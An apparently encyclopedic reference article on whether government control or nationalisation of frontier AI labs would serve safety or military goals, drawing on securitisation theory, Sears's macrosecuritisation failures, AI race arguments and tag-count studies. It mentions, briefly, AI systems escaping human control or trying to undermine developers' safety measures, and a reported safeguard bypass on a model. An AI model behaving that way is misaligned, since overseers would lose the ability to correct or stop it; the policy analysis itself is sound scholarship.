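# Would government control of advanced AI serve military or safety goals? The securitisation of AI development

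## What do securitisation and government control of AI mean?

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics seem justified. Scholars of international relations have developed the idea since the late 1980s, mostly in studies of migration, the environment and health, and some now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). For AI, these measures are mostly forms of government control over the companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable models at the time. Some people who fear advanced AI want governments to take that control, while others expect that a government with that control would use the technology for military purposes.

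Suppose a government takes over an AI laboratory because its newest model can find unknown flaws in almost any software. Both criminals and the government's own intelligence services would want such a model. Officials could restrict access to it, lend it to people who fix software, or use it to attack a rival's networks. The capability that made the model dangerous enough to justify the takeover also makes the last option attractive. Parts of this have already happened without a government takeover. In 2026 the American company Anthropic kept its model Mythos from general release and gave it only to selected technology firms and organisations responsible for critical software. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 article in the Cairo Review, cites reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which has both an offensive and a defensive mission, was using Mythos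 to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security* (1998). In a "securitising move", an actor presents something as a threat to the survival of a referent object, the thing to be protected, which may be a nation or humanity. The actor asks an audience to accept exceptional measures, such as secrecy or the suspension of ordinary rules. The issue counts as securitised once the audience accepts the claim, though Rita Floyd, in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* (2020), reads the 1998 text as also requiring emergency action that breaks free of established rules. A minister who told parliament that an AI laboratory's model endangered the nation, and asked for the power to seize it, would be making a securitising move, which would fail if parliament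 refused.

The theory is weak on whose agreement securitisation requires. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, gives the example of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair did not win over the public but winning the vote in Parliament was enough. A government could likewise take over an AI laboratory with legislative approval but without public support.

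People who raise an alarm often rely on others to act on it. Arms manufacturers and environmental groups both ask for emergency measures that only more powerful bodies, usually states, can carry out. Floyd describes their role as requesting securitisation. AI researchers who warn governments of catastrophe are in much the same position, because others will hold any exceptional powers they ask for.

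Wæver (1995), in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, treated "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise or a bet does. By calling a development a security problem, a representative of the state claims a special right to use any means necessary to block it. Those in power can therefore use securitisation to gain control of an issue. Wæver also thought that, because of the word's history, discussing pollution, for example, as a security problem evokes threat and defence and gives the state a leading role that it may not deserve.

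Saying that someone has securitised AI does not settle whether its dangers are real. A successful securitisation is evidence that somebody persuaded an audience, and audiences accept true claims as well as false ones. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka begin with a false one, George W. Bush's claim that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, which most Americans came to believe. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, uses the Islamic State group, whose attacks in Europe no securitisation theorist disputes. Both cases fit the theory equally well. Some of its proponents go further and hold that issues are not threatening in themselves and become security problems when someone calls them that. This is plausible if "security problem" means a political status, but a model that could help somebody make a pathogen could do so whatever anyone called it.

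Later scholars, including Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, shifted their attention from dramatic speeches and emergency votes to the daily work of police, border guards and intelligence officers, and to the databases and rules they use. In their view, routines can turn a subject into a security matter without anyone arguing for it in public. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite research on airport waiting zones, where authorities hold people under conditions that look exceptional but are based on ordinary law. If that is right, the absence of a declared emergency is weak evidence that a subject has not been securitised.

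*How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* (Davutoğlu, 2026) describes something similar in the United States. Defence units experiment with frontier models, federal agencies seek early access, security officials consult company executives, and procurement rules change to suit AI products. Each step looks administrative, but together they bring the technology into the national security system. The essay is short and does not measure how far this process has gone, so it is more useful for explaining how the process works than for proving its outcome.

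### Threats, risks and normal politics

Security language can be threat-based or risk-based. In threat-based framing, speakers name an enemy and call for exceptional measures, while in risk-based framing they name conditions that could cause harm and call for precaution and regulation. In normal politics, they treat the subject as one that governments can manage by trading it off against other goods.

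In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for these patterns in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, tagging passages by theme and counting the tags. Their clearest example of threat-based framing is a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress. The report refers to China 696 times, and 10.67% of its tags concern militarisation, against 3.34% for regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, their example of risk-based framing, 1.60% of tags concern militarisation and 20.32% concern regulation. Their example of normal politics is a 2024 State Department statement that describes no hostile power, uses no military language and presents nothing as needing protection.

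Tag counts measure a text's vocabulary, which can mislead readers about the powers behind it. For example, the 2023 order used the language of risk management, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that the reporting it demanded is standard practice in aviation and pharmaceuticals. But Biden based that demand on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

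The referent object, meaning what is to be protected, matters as well as the framing. National securitisation aims to protect the nation, usually from a rival state. Macrosecuritisation takes place above the level of the state, and here the term means securitisation that aims to protect humanity. The best-known AI example is a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat-based because it invokes extinction and sets AI beside dangers that have called for exceptional measures before, though the label is slightly awkward for a text that names no enemy. They class the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, as risk-based because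 they describe existential danger but call for research and international governance.

Macrosecuritisation is hard to achieve. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) recall the theory's older argument that states and similar groups easily cast each other as threats, whereas those who make claims on behalf of the whole world have difficulty finding an audience. The political scientist Nathan Sears later blamed great-power rivalry for the failure of most attempts at macrosecuritisation.

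### From reporting duties to ownership

Nationalisation means government ownership or direct operation of an AI company or project. Soft nationalisation leaves the company in private hands but controls it through contracts, legal powers, security rules, release reviews or minority stakes. These differ a good deal in how much control they take from the company.

Reporting duties give the government the least control. Developers must tell it about large training runs, computing clusters and the results of safety tests, as the 2023 US executive order on AI required. In a stronger version, the government would station officials inside the company, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

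Release conditions go further because they affect release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a developer may offer a model. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government 30 days' access to a model before release, with classified testing, but did not require a licence. The government also brought about a temporary restriction on Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5, because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. It gave no public evidence, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The Cairo Review considered the technical dispute less important than the lack of clarity about who had the authority to decide it. Cloud providers, intelligence agencies, White House officials and Anthropic seem to have improvised.

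At the level of classified work and priority access, the government becomes a customer that the company can't easily refuse. Some development moves into secure facilities, staff need security clearances, and government orders get computing power first. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 over permitted military uses arose at this level.

A minority stake gives the government a shareholder's influence, which can be out of proportion to the size of the stake if it includes a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 Trump showed interest in public stakes in AI laboratories.

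The last form of government control is full or majority ownership. American precedents include the railway company Conrail in 1976 and General Motors in 2009. Both were rescues of failing businesses, so they are poor guides to seizing a thriving one.

The Cairo Review presents much the same instruments as stages of escalation. Government first seeks visibility, then requires its permission for training or deployment, then draws the laboratory into classified and military work. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if those stages fall short, or after a crisis. Four kinds of event could speed this up: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a leap in capability that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The reasons to expect the slow route are mainly practical. The leading laboratories are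 tied to cloud contracts, chip purchases and consumer products, and a seizure would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that courts would take years to settle. A government that can get the access it wants by contract has little reason to seize a laboratory. This is a forecast, and governments need not take the stages in order.

The term "soft nationalisation" can also be applied too broadly. A single reporting duty is only regulation. Airlines and drug companies report to regulators constantly, and nobody calls them nationalised. The term is useful when several instruments together let officials override a company on what it builds or who may use it. Government control doesn't always require securitisation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that reporting duties fit comfortably within normal politics, but that a regime in which government registered,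 monitored and controlled every AI system above a certain capability would probably need securitisation first.

### Safety goals and military goals

A safety goal is to make serious harm from AI less likely, whether from misuse, accident or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A military goal is to make a state better able to deter, spy on or defeat its rivals. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so the same laboratory can serve either goal.

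The two overlap most clearly in the protection of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. An American government might order companies to guard the weights purely to keep them from China, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that this would also keep them from terrorists and criminals. Network defence is similar, since hospitals and armies both want to find the holes in their software before an attacker does. Davutoğlu sees the two vocabularies converging, as companies talk about guardrails against misuse and officials talk about resistance to attack, often when describing the same work.

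Military and safety goals conflict when making AI safer would reduce a country's military advantage. A government may have reason to delay a model it fears is dangerous, but fear of a rival is a reason to hurry. A government that wants to prevent an accident anywhere also has reason to tell its rival what it discovers about how models escape control, even though secrecy would better serve its military advantage. Both goals call for guarding model weights and patching networks, so these measures are little evidence of which goal a government is pursuing, and its own statements aren't much better evidence.

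### Four tests

The four tests that follow are this reference's own and not an established method. They ask about arrangements that outsiders can in principle check.

One indication of whether government control serves safety or military goals is who can stop the work. It points to safety if a body with no interest in using the model, such as an independent regulator or a court, can halt training or deployment even when the armed forces want to continue. If only the intended users can do so, it points to military goals. A power to block public release is ambiguous, because it doesn't restrain the state if intelligence agencies remain free to run the model that the company can't release.

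Who sees the safety findings is one sign of whether government control serves safety or military goals. If the aim is safety, news of a dangerous failure should reach the people who could repeat it, including other developers, outside researchers and, for the gravest failures, foreign governments. Military programmes tend to keep their failures secret because a rival could exploit them. Some secrecy also serves safety, such as withholding instructions for making a pathogen, so the test is whether officials withhold only the hazardous details or also the fact that the failure happened.

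Government spending on evaluating AI systems, researching how to control them and investigating incidents points to safety goals, while spending on weapons, targeting and offensive cyber operations points to military ones. Security spending supports both, so it should not count as evidence of either. Staffing can be a better indicator than budgets, since a safety office with a large grant but no experienced engineers will not find much.

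One test is what a programme does when the threat from a rival fades. A dangerous model is still dangerous after a competitor falls behind, so a programme with safety goals should keep its safeguards. It should also slow down, since it has lost its strongest justification for hurrying. If it drops the safeguards, or finds a new rival and carries on at the same speed, the original danger was probably not what drove it. This test is the hardest to apply to a programme that is still running, because the rival has to fade first.

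## How could a warning about AI danger lead to a military programme?

Critics of government control describe the following sequence. Experts warn officials that advanced AI could destroy humanity or give whoever controls it overwhelming power. Officials take this as a description of a decisive weapon. They then set out to protect the nation instead of humanity, and come to see a rival state as the main threat instead of the technology. Secrecy excludes the people who would object, and officials begin to value speed over caution. The government ends up with a military AI programme that the original warning helped to justify.

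Each step is plausible, but the whole sequence may still be unlikely. If each of the five steps after the warning had an 80% chance of following from the one before it, about a third of warnings would lead to a military programme. These numbers are only illustrative, and they don't cover other routes to one, since a government can want military AI without being warned about its dangers.

### From a danger to a weapon

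Sometimes the expert, rather than the official, presents the danger as a weapon. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could match human abilities by 2027 and then quickly pass them by automating AI research. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, quotes his prediction that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will be "the United States' most important national defense project". He thought it would give its owner a decisive advantage even over a country with nuclear weapons, so an official who understood him correctly could conclude that AI is a weapon.

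According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. They also tend to agree that a race for the technology could include an arms race in its military applications. "Decisive weapon" therefore describes some possible uses of AI fairly well, but not AI in general.

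### Why states fail to protect humanity

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears developed the fullest theory of why states protect themselves instead of humanity. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a security policy centred on humanity's survival. In his doctoral dissertation, finished shortly before his death in March 2023, he asked why states so rarely adopt such a policy. He called the usual outcome "macrosecuritization failure". In such a failure, someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do too little to remove or reduce the danger.

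Sears examined ten attempts. Four succeeded at least in part. They concerned the ozone hole, biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, and nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The six that failed concerned the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI.

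Sears argues that two accounts of security compete in each case, one in which humanity is in danger and states should restrain themselves together, and another in which the nation is in danger and needs to be stronger than its rivals. No world body can act for humanity, so the great powers choose which account to follow. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page that reproduces the dissertation's abstract, lists three influences on their choice: the stability of the distribution of power, the power and aims of the domestic advocates on each side, and political leaders' beliefs about threats. When these favour the national account, leaders fear the rival more than the shared danger. In the 1940s, for example, they came to fear losing a nuclear arms race more than they feared the weapons, and the plan for international control failed. If Sears is right, a warning about superintelligence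 that could lead friendly powers to sign a treaty could also start a race if the powers were hostile.

Sears had only ten cases and studied just three in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. The convention is the only success among the three. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, asked whether it should count as one, given that the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. If it shouldn't, the detailed studies contain no success to compare with the failures. Belfield also suggested that Sears had left out a good example of great powers agreeing, the control of anti-ballistic missiles. Sears also counted AI as a failure before anyone knew the outcome.

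Other scholars agree that such attempts usually fail but explain the failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, apply a stricter standard for success than Sears and find none on nuclear weapons or climate change. They argue that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as permanent. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) suggests that states keep nuclear deterrence partly because the routine gives them a stable sense of their place in the world.

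A warning may also fail because people accept it too late. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears and uses the history of the atomic bomb. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, says that when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity, and President Truman was only half persuaded. By the time most people accepted the danger, governments had built so much around the bomb that giving it up was difficult. Deterrence also seems to make major wars rarer, while future generations bear most of the risk that it will one day fail. The author thinks AI could follow the same pattern if each new model brings a profit and only a small chance of disaster. In that case, a warning could fail even among powers that trusted each other.

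Sears's definition also risks circularity. He counts an attempt as a failure if states did too little about the danger, so it is true by definition that a failure leaves the danger in place. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford researcher who has applied the theory to AI, partly concedes this. He calls the definition slippery and can imagine macrosecuritisation failing while states still act effectively. But he maintains that evidence can test the claim that national securitisation causes the failures. To test it, a researcher would have to establish which account of security prevailed before looking at the outcome, rather than inferring from a failed treaty that national thinking must have won.

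### Naming China as the threat

Futerman used Sears's theory to criticise *Situational Awareness*. By his count, Aschenbrenner wrote "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of seven uses of the word "existential", Futerman found only one that clearly refers to a danger AI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner also wrote that he worried most about China or another adversary stealing the weights of a model able to do AI research. Futerman concluded that the essays present the United States as what must be protected and China as the threat, a combination that Sears associated with failure.

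The word counts are weaker evidence than they look, because a writer can discuss loss of control at length without using the word "humanity". Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead over China partly to make time for safety. He argued that a lead of one or two years would let the United States spend an extra six months on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His recommendations are better evidence of his priorities. He dismissed a pause in a few words and called for a state project to stay ahead of China.

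Futerman thinks this reasoning is circular, since Aschenbrenner rejects a pause because of the race and accepts the race because a pause is not an option. He adds that Aschenbrenner's own forecast makes a pause easier. If superintelligence is so expensive that only a few governments can pay for it, only those few have to agree to stop, and without a national emergency they may not want to spend the money. But this argument holds only if private investors won't pay. Axios quotes Aschenbrenner as expecting big technology companies to invest "many hundreds of billions" each, which would fund much of the development without a state project.

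Like Aschenbrenner, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) treats China as the main threat. It describes the country as an aggressive adversary with the talent, energy and chips to compete, and warns that Chinese components could hide means of sabotage in American data centres. Such warnings work only if their audience accepts them. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) separates commercial artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can, from the AGI that states build for intelligence and war. He expects some audiences to resist warnings about China. He argues that political leaders think about distant rivals in abstract terms, whereas companies and engineers who work with foreigners every day know them from concrete experience. European firms that are happy with Chinese hardware may therefore ignore American warnings about it.

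Max argues that hostility between states affects commerce mainly through deliberate decisions, such as export controls and visa rules, so a government could choose not to impose them. He relies on an analogy with Europe's trade with Russia, which continued for years despite bad political relations. But Europe sharply cut its imports of Russian gas after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so commercial ties may offer less protection than he hopes.

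### Secrecy and speed

Officials who want to protect the nation have reason to hide AI work from foreign rivals, which also hides it from critics at home. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht describes how the government can then dismiss outside experts by saying they know nothing about the real capabilities, which are secret. It can also remove decisions about risk from democratic oversight by calling them a matter of national security, and only people with access to the secret work can take a full part in the debate. Futerman cites the precedent of the atomic scientists who wanted international control and lost influence once the security establishment had taken over the subject. The comparison is not exact, because AI companies already keep a great deal secret. Classification would make this secrecy stricter, and an employee who disclosed a safety problem could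 go to prison.

Officials can also believe they are in a race when they are not. Futerman's examples are the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead, and the Manhattan Project, which continued after Germany's attempt to build an atomic bomb had failed. He therefore doubts that a government with a comfortable lead would use it to slow down, as Aschenbrenner hoped. Officials would have to stop treating AI as a matter of national survival just after using that argument to gain the lead.

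Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that the case for racing is self-defeating. They start from two assumptions behind that case: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states put their survival first. On those assumptions, a nuclear power that sees its rival about to build superintelligence has a strong reason to attack before the rival succeeds. They also argue that the race would make loss of control more likely and undermine liberal democracy.

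They describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer that both held back, and races only because it fears that the other will. If the two governments are in a trust dilemma, calling the rival an existential threat does harm because it gives both more reason to expect a race. Inspections that let each government see what the other is doing would help.

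The argument's weak point is its assumption that AI would give one side a decisive advantage. If the advantage is large but not decisive, the rival has less reason to attack first, and both governments have an ordinary military reason to compete. That would be less alarming but still dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

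### Predictions that help to come true

Leicht mainly worries about people who treat a security takeover of AI as inevitable. He was responding in early 2025 to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers should deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening sabotage. In Leicht's view, when influential people predict that security agencies will soon take a leading role in AI, others prepare by rewriting their own proposals in the language of security. Money and draft policies follow, so belief in the prediction brings it closer to coming true. Meanwhile, the debate moves from whether the change is a good idea to how best to carry it out.

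The people who make these predictions often stand to gain. Leading AI developers would get a close relationship with government that new competitors could not match, and companies that sell AI to the armed forces would get long contracts. Wang's company, Scale AI, had just won a large contract. Safety advocates may hope that Republicans who would never regulate AI as a commercial product would agree to make it safer as a strategic one. Leicht allows that some people may only mean that AI will be very important.

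A motive doesn't show that a prediction is wrong or that it changed anything. Leicht's closest thing to an example is a joke about hurrying to rename the safety institute. Britain had just renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but that is a much smaller change than starting a military programme.

He also argued that the outcome was still open. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the American defence budget, and Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. China's government seemed to treat its AI laboratories more like car makers than arms makers. Private investors were already paying for progress, so a state takeover would add much less to AI development than it had to work on the atomic bomb.

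Part of this is out of date. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Trump's order on testing models before release and the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos all came later, in 2026. Leicht's theory would predict these events, but they fit a simpler explanation just as well, which is that the forecasters may have been right about what AI would be able to do. An intelligence agency would want a model that finds software flaws even if nobody had predicted a takeover.

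The same objection applies to the whole sequence, because armed forces may want AI for what it can do, whatever anyone says about its dangers. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President Vance warned that "hostile foreign adversaries" were using AI as a weapon (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). He was not repeating safety researchers' fears, since he also told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. National security language isn't always used to argue for government control. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds it throughout the advice that AI companies gave the Trump administration on its AI policy, and Amazon used it to argue for "technological dynamism and open markets".

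Even if the military's interest in AI came first, warnings may still affect which powers a government obtains. A minister would struggle to justify seizing a company by saying that its product is useful to the army, but would find it easier if respected scientists had said that the product could end the world. On this view, the warning makes exceptional measures acceptable to people who would otherwise refuse them. This version of the argument seems more defensible but is harder to test, because one has to show that the government would not have obtained those powers without the warning.

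### How safety language can lower standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, describe a different mechanism, which does not require a government takeover. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and safety organisations have changed the meaning of established safety terms, and that the new meanings make it easier for armed forces to adopt unreliable systems.

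They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr thought engineers should estimate how dangerous a technology was and society should decide how much danger to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. Engineers still use numerical limits like this. At the strictest of four common levels, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

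A safety case, in this tradition, is an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies use the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not try to undermine its developer's safety measures, without quantifying the claim or specifying a use. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but AI developers usually use it to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model, which reveals little about whether the model can identify a military target.

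An officer responsible for approving a system may see familiar words and assume that the system has met the standard they usually refer to. Talk of a race with China adds pressure to approve it quickly. As an example of the looser approach, Khlaaf and Myers West cite Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence. The task force tested general capabilities instead of applying traditional safety methods, and a unit meant for "rapid user-centric experimentation" later replaced it.

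Khlaaf and Myers West make a good case that the words have changed meaning. It is less clear that this has lowered military standards. The Pentagon has its own safety standard for weapons, and its officials can tell a company's promises from an engineering assessment. The Navy's chief information officer, for example, advised against using commercial models in operations because of their security flaws. Khlaaf and Myers West also regard existential risk from AI as speculative, but a reader can disagree and still accept that a test for one danger doesn't provide evidence about another.

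### Who speaks for humanity?

If national securitisation is the problem, the obvious remedy is to persuade governments that AI threatens everyone. Futerman thinks this is possible. Leading AI companies have publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction, so they would find it harder to deny the danger than oil companies did with climate change. Halting the most advanced AI development would also disrupt far fewer lives than emergency climate action.

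Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that security politics would become safe if it protected humanity instead of the nation. They are replying to Sears, who assumed that security works the same way whether it protects a nation or a species. They point out that modern ideas of security developed alongside the national security institutions of the 1940s, and that people may apply those institutions' habits to the whole planet. The most powerful states would probably decide what humanity needs, and they could pursue their own interests in its name. Sears had some sympathy with this criticism. In a 2020 conversation that Belfield recounts, he admitted to "papering-over difference" in his own work.

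Risk-based language may help less than expected. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells associate it with precaution and regulation, but Hobson and Corry see a danger in applying security measures to risks. A threat is specific, and the emergency can end when the threat does. Risks include anything that might one day make a disaster possible, so guarding against them has no obvious end. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could let small groups destroy civilisation. They think this idea leads to surveillance of the whole planet and to police acting before anyone has committed a crime.

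Hobson and Corry's argument is theoretical and does not show how often protection in humanity's name has ended this way, but it could happen with AI. An international agency with the power to inspect every large data centre might stop a dangerous training run that no single country could prevent. The states that controlled the agency could also use it to deny models to everyone else while keeping them for their own armed forces.

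## Does talk of AI danger push governments towards military measures?

In the 25 American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied, passages they tagged "catastrophic" also had the tag "regulation" 19 times and never had the tag "militarisation". Military language appeared with mentions of an adversary. This counts against a simple link between talk of danger and militarisation, but these counts can't show what caused a government to act. The few relevant experiments and surveys have mostly involved members of the public, who don't decide what governments build.

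### Catastrophe and adversaries in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected government texts from the websites of executive departments, such as the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. They kept documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, including some that went against the idea that AI is dangerous. The technical texts included the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The press texts came from CNN and the New York Times. Because government documents had to mention security or risk to be included, the sample can show how such documents differ from one another, but not how often the government discusses AI in terms of security or risk.

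The researchers began with a list of tags based on securitisation theory, added others after a first reading, and ended up with 30. They counted how often each tag appeared and how often each pair appeared together. "Security" was the most common, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarisation" had 575 and "regulation" had 457.

Militarisation is more than six times as prominent in the report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as in Biden's 2023 executive order, and regulation is more than six times as prominent in the order as in the report. But the commission's job was to advise on AI and national security, and the order's purpose was to set rules for federal agencies and developers. The documents would probably have differed in this way even if the commission and the Biden administration had agreed about how dangerous AI was.

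*Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2020 paper by the Congressional Research Service, shows the problem more clearly. Militarisation accounts for 43.7% of its tags, about four times the commission's share, yet the service briefs Congress and does not recommend policies. It is hard to write about AI and national security without discussing armed forces.

The pairs of tags are more informative, because they connect ways of describing AI with the responses that writers discussed alongside them.

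| Tag | With militarisation | With regulation | With control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 0 | 19 | 41 |
| Adversary | 18 | 1 | 13 |
| Threat | 11 | 7 | 14 |
| Risk | 27 | 66 | 106 |

The absence of pairings between "catastrophic" and militarisation is unlikely to be only a result of small numbers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list 456 pairings for "risk", about 6% of them with militarisation. At that rate, about six of the 108 pairings for "catastrophic" would have been with militarisation. Even *Situational Awareness*, which discusses both the dangers of superintelligence and its military value, supplied none.

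The zero could still arise because scientists and defence officials write about different subjects. The statements from the International Dialogues repeatedly use the word "catastrophic", and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did not find the same urgency in American government documents. Scientists who want international governance have little reason to discuss weapons, and defence officials have little reason to discuss extinction. If each group keeps to its own subject, the two tags will rarely appear together, however much one group influences the other.

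A more serious problem is that critics of securitisation don't expect the two tags to appear in the same passage. If officials turn a warning about humanity into one about the nation, "adversary" may have replaced "catastrophic" by the time anyone proposes a military programme. The two words would then appear in different documents, perhaps years apart, and a count of pairs within passages would miss the connection. The table is good evidence that the people warning of catastrophe were not asking for military measures in these texts, but weak evidence about what officials later did with the warnings.

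"Control", the word most often paired with "catastrophic" in the table, is also hard to interpret. It can refer to people's ability to stop a machine, to limits on chip exports or to a government's power over a company. Of these, critics of nationalisation fear only the last.

Word counts also cannot show that language caused a policy, even when the two match, because officials can choose their language to suit decisions they have already made. A government that has decided to buy military AI will probably talk about an enemy, and one that has decided to impose reporting duties will probably talk about risks. The same weakness affects Futerman's tally of "national security" and "humanity" in Aschenbrenner's essays.

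### Where warnings and rivalry talk have led

Warnings of catastrophe have reached governments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are critical of such warnings, give several examples. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning to the European Parliament. A year later Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who shares that concern, became chair of a working group on the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety also helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for some harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

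All of these are examples of regulation or attempts at it. But California has no weapons programme, and the Commission deals with AI mainly as a regulator, so any response to a warning from either was likely to be regulation. A better test would be a warning to a government that could choose between regulating a technology and arming itself with it.

Bareis and colleagues also point to the Trump administration's ties to the technology investors Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, which they think helped make existential risk central to American policy. This example is much less convincing. Musk did call AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, but Andreessen has written against AI safety regulation and, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, argued that the greatest risk of AI was that China would come to dominate it. Vice President Vance,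 whom Bareis and colleagues also name, dismissed worries about safety in his Paris speech. Andreessen and Vance were warning about a rival and used the warning to argue against the measures safety advocates wanted.

Bareis and colleagues' work is mainly a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found 233 records in two academic databases and removed duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject. At least two of the three reviewers read each remaining paper. Almost none of the 81 discussed the political, economic and material conditions for advanced AI, such as investment, chips and relations between states, and most treated AI as an agent that develops by itself. Bareis and colleagues argue that this makes the predictions implausible and distracts regulators from present harms. They did not study militarisation, but what the papers left out may matter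 there too, since a warning that doesn't mention institutions leaves officials to decide which one should act on it.

Companies have often used talk of rivalry to ask for less government, as Amazon did in its advice to the Trump administration. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri also quotes the advice that OpenAI and Google sent in March 2025. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. Abiri says this advice rests on the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws also said that America would lose to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law.

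Abiri's quotations show that companies made this argument, but not how many did or whether it changed any official's mind. They are also a poor fit for threat-based framing, because these companies named an enemy but asked the state to leave them alone.

Others have used the same rivalry to ask for government support. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post the day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer reports that an accompanying letter set out a five-point plan. The AI Now Institute has traced how race rhetoric grew from an occasional talking point into the basis of joint initiatives between government, the armed forces and industry, which treat AI companies as strategic national assets. The same rhetoric has come up in arguments over competition law, privacy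 and industrial policy. Speakers' requests seem to depend at least as much on what they want from the government as on the threat they describe.

### The campaign against killer robots

Alarm about AI weapons has not produced the ban that campaigners wanted. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which non-governmental organisations formed in October 2012, sought to ban weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision. Almost 200 organisations joined, and thousands of experts and more than 20 Nobel peace laureates supported it, but after ten years there was still no treaty.

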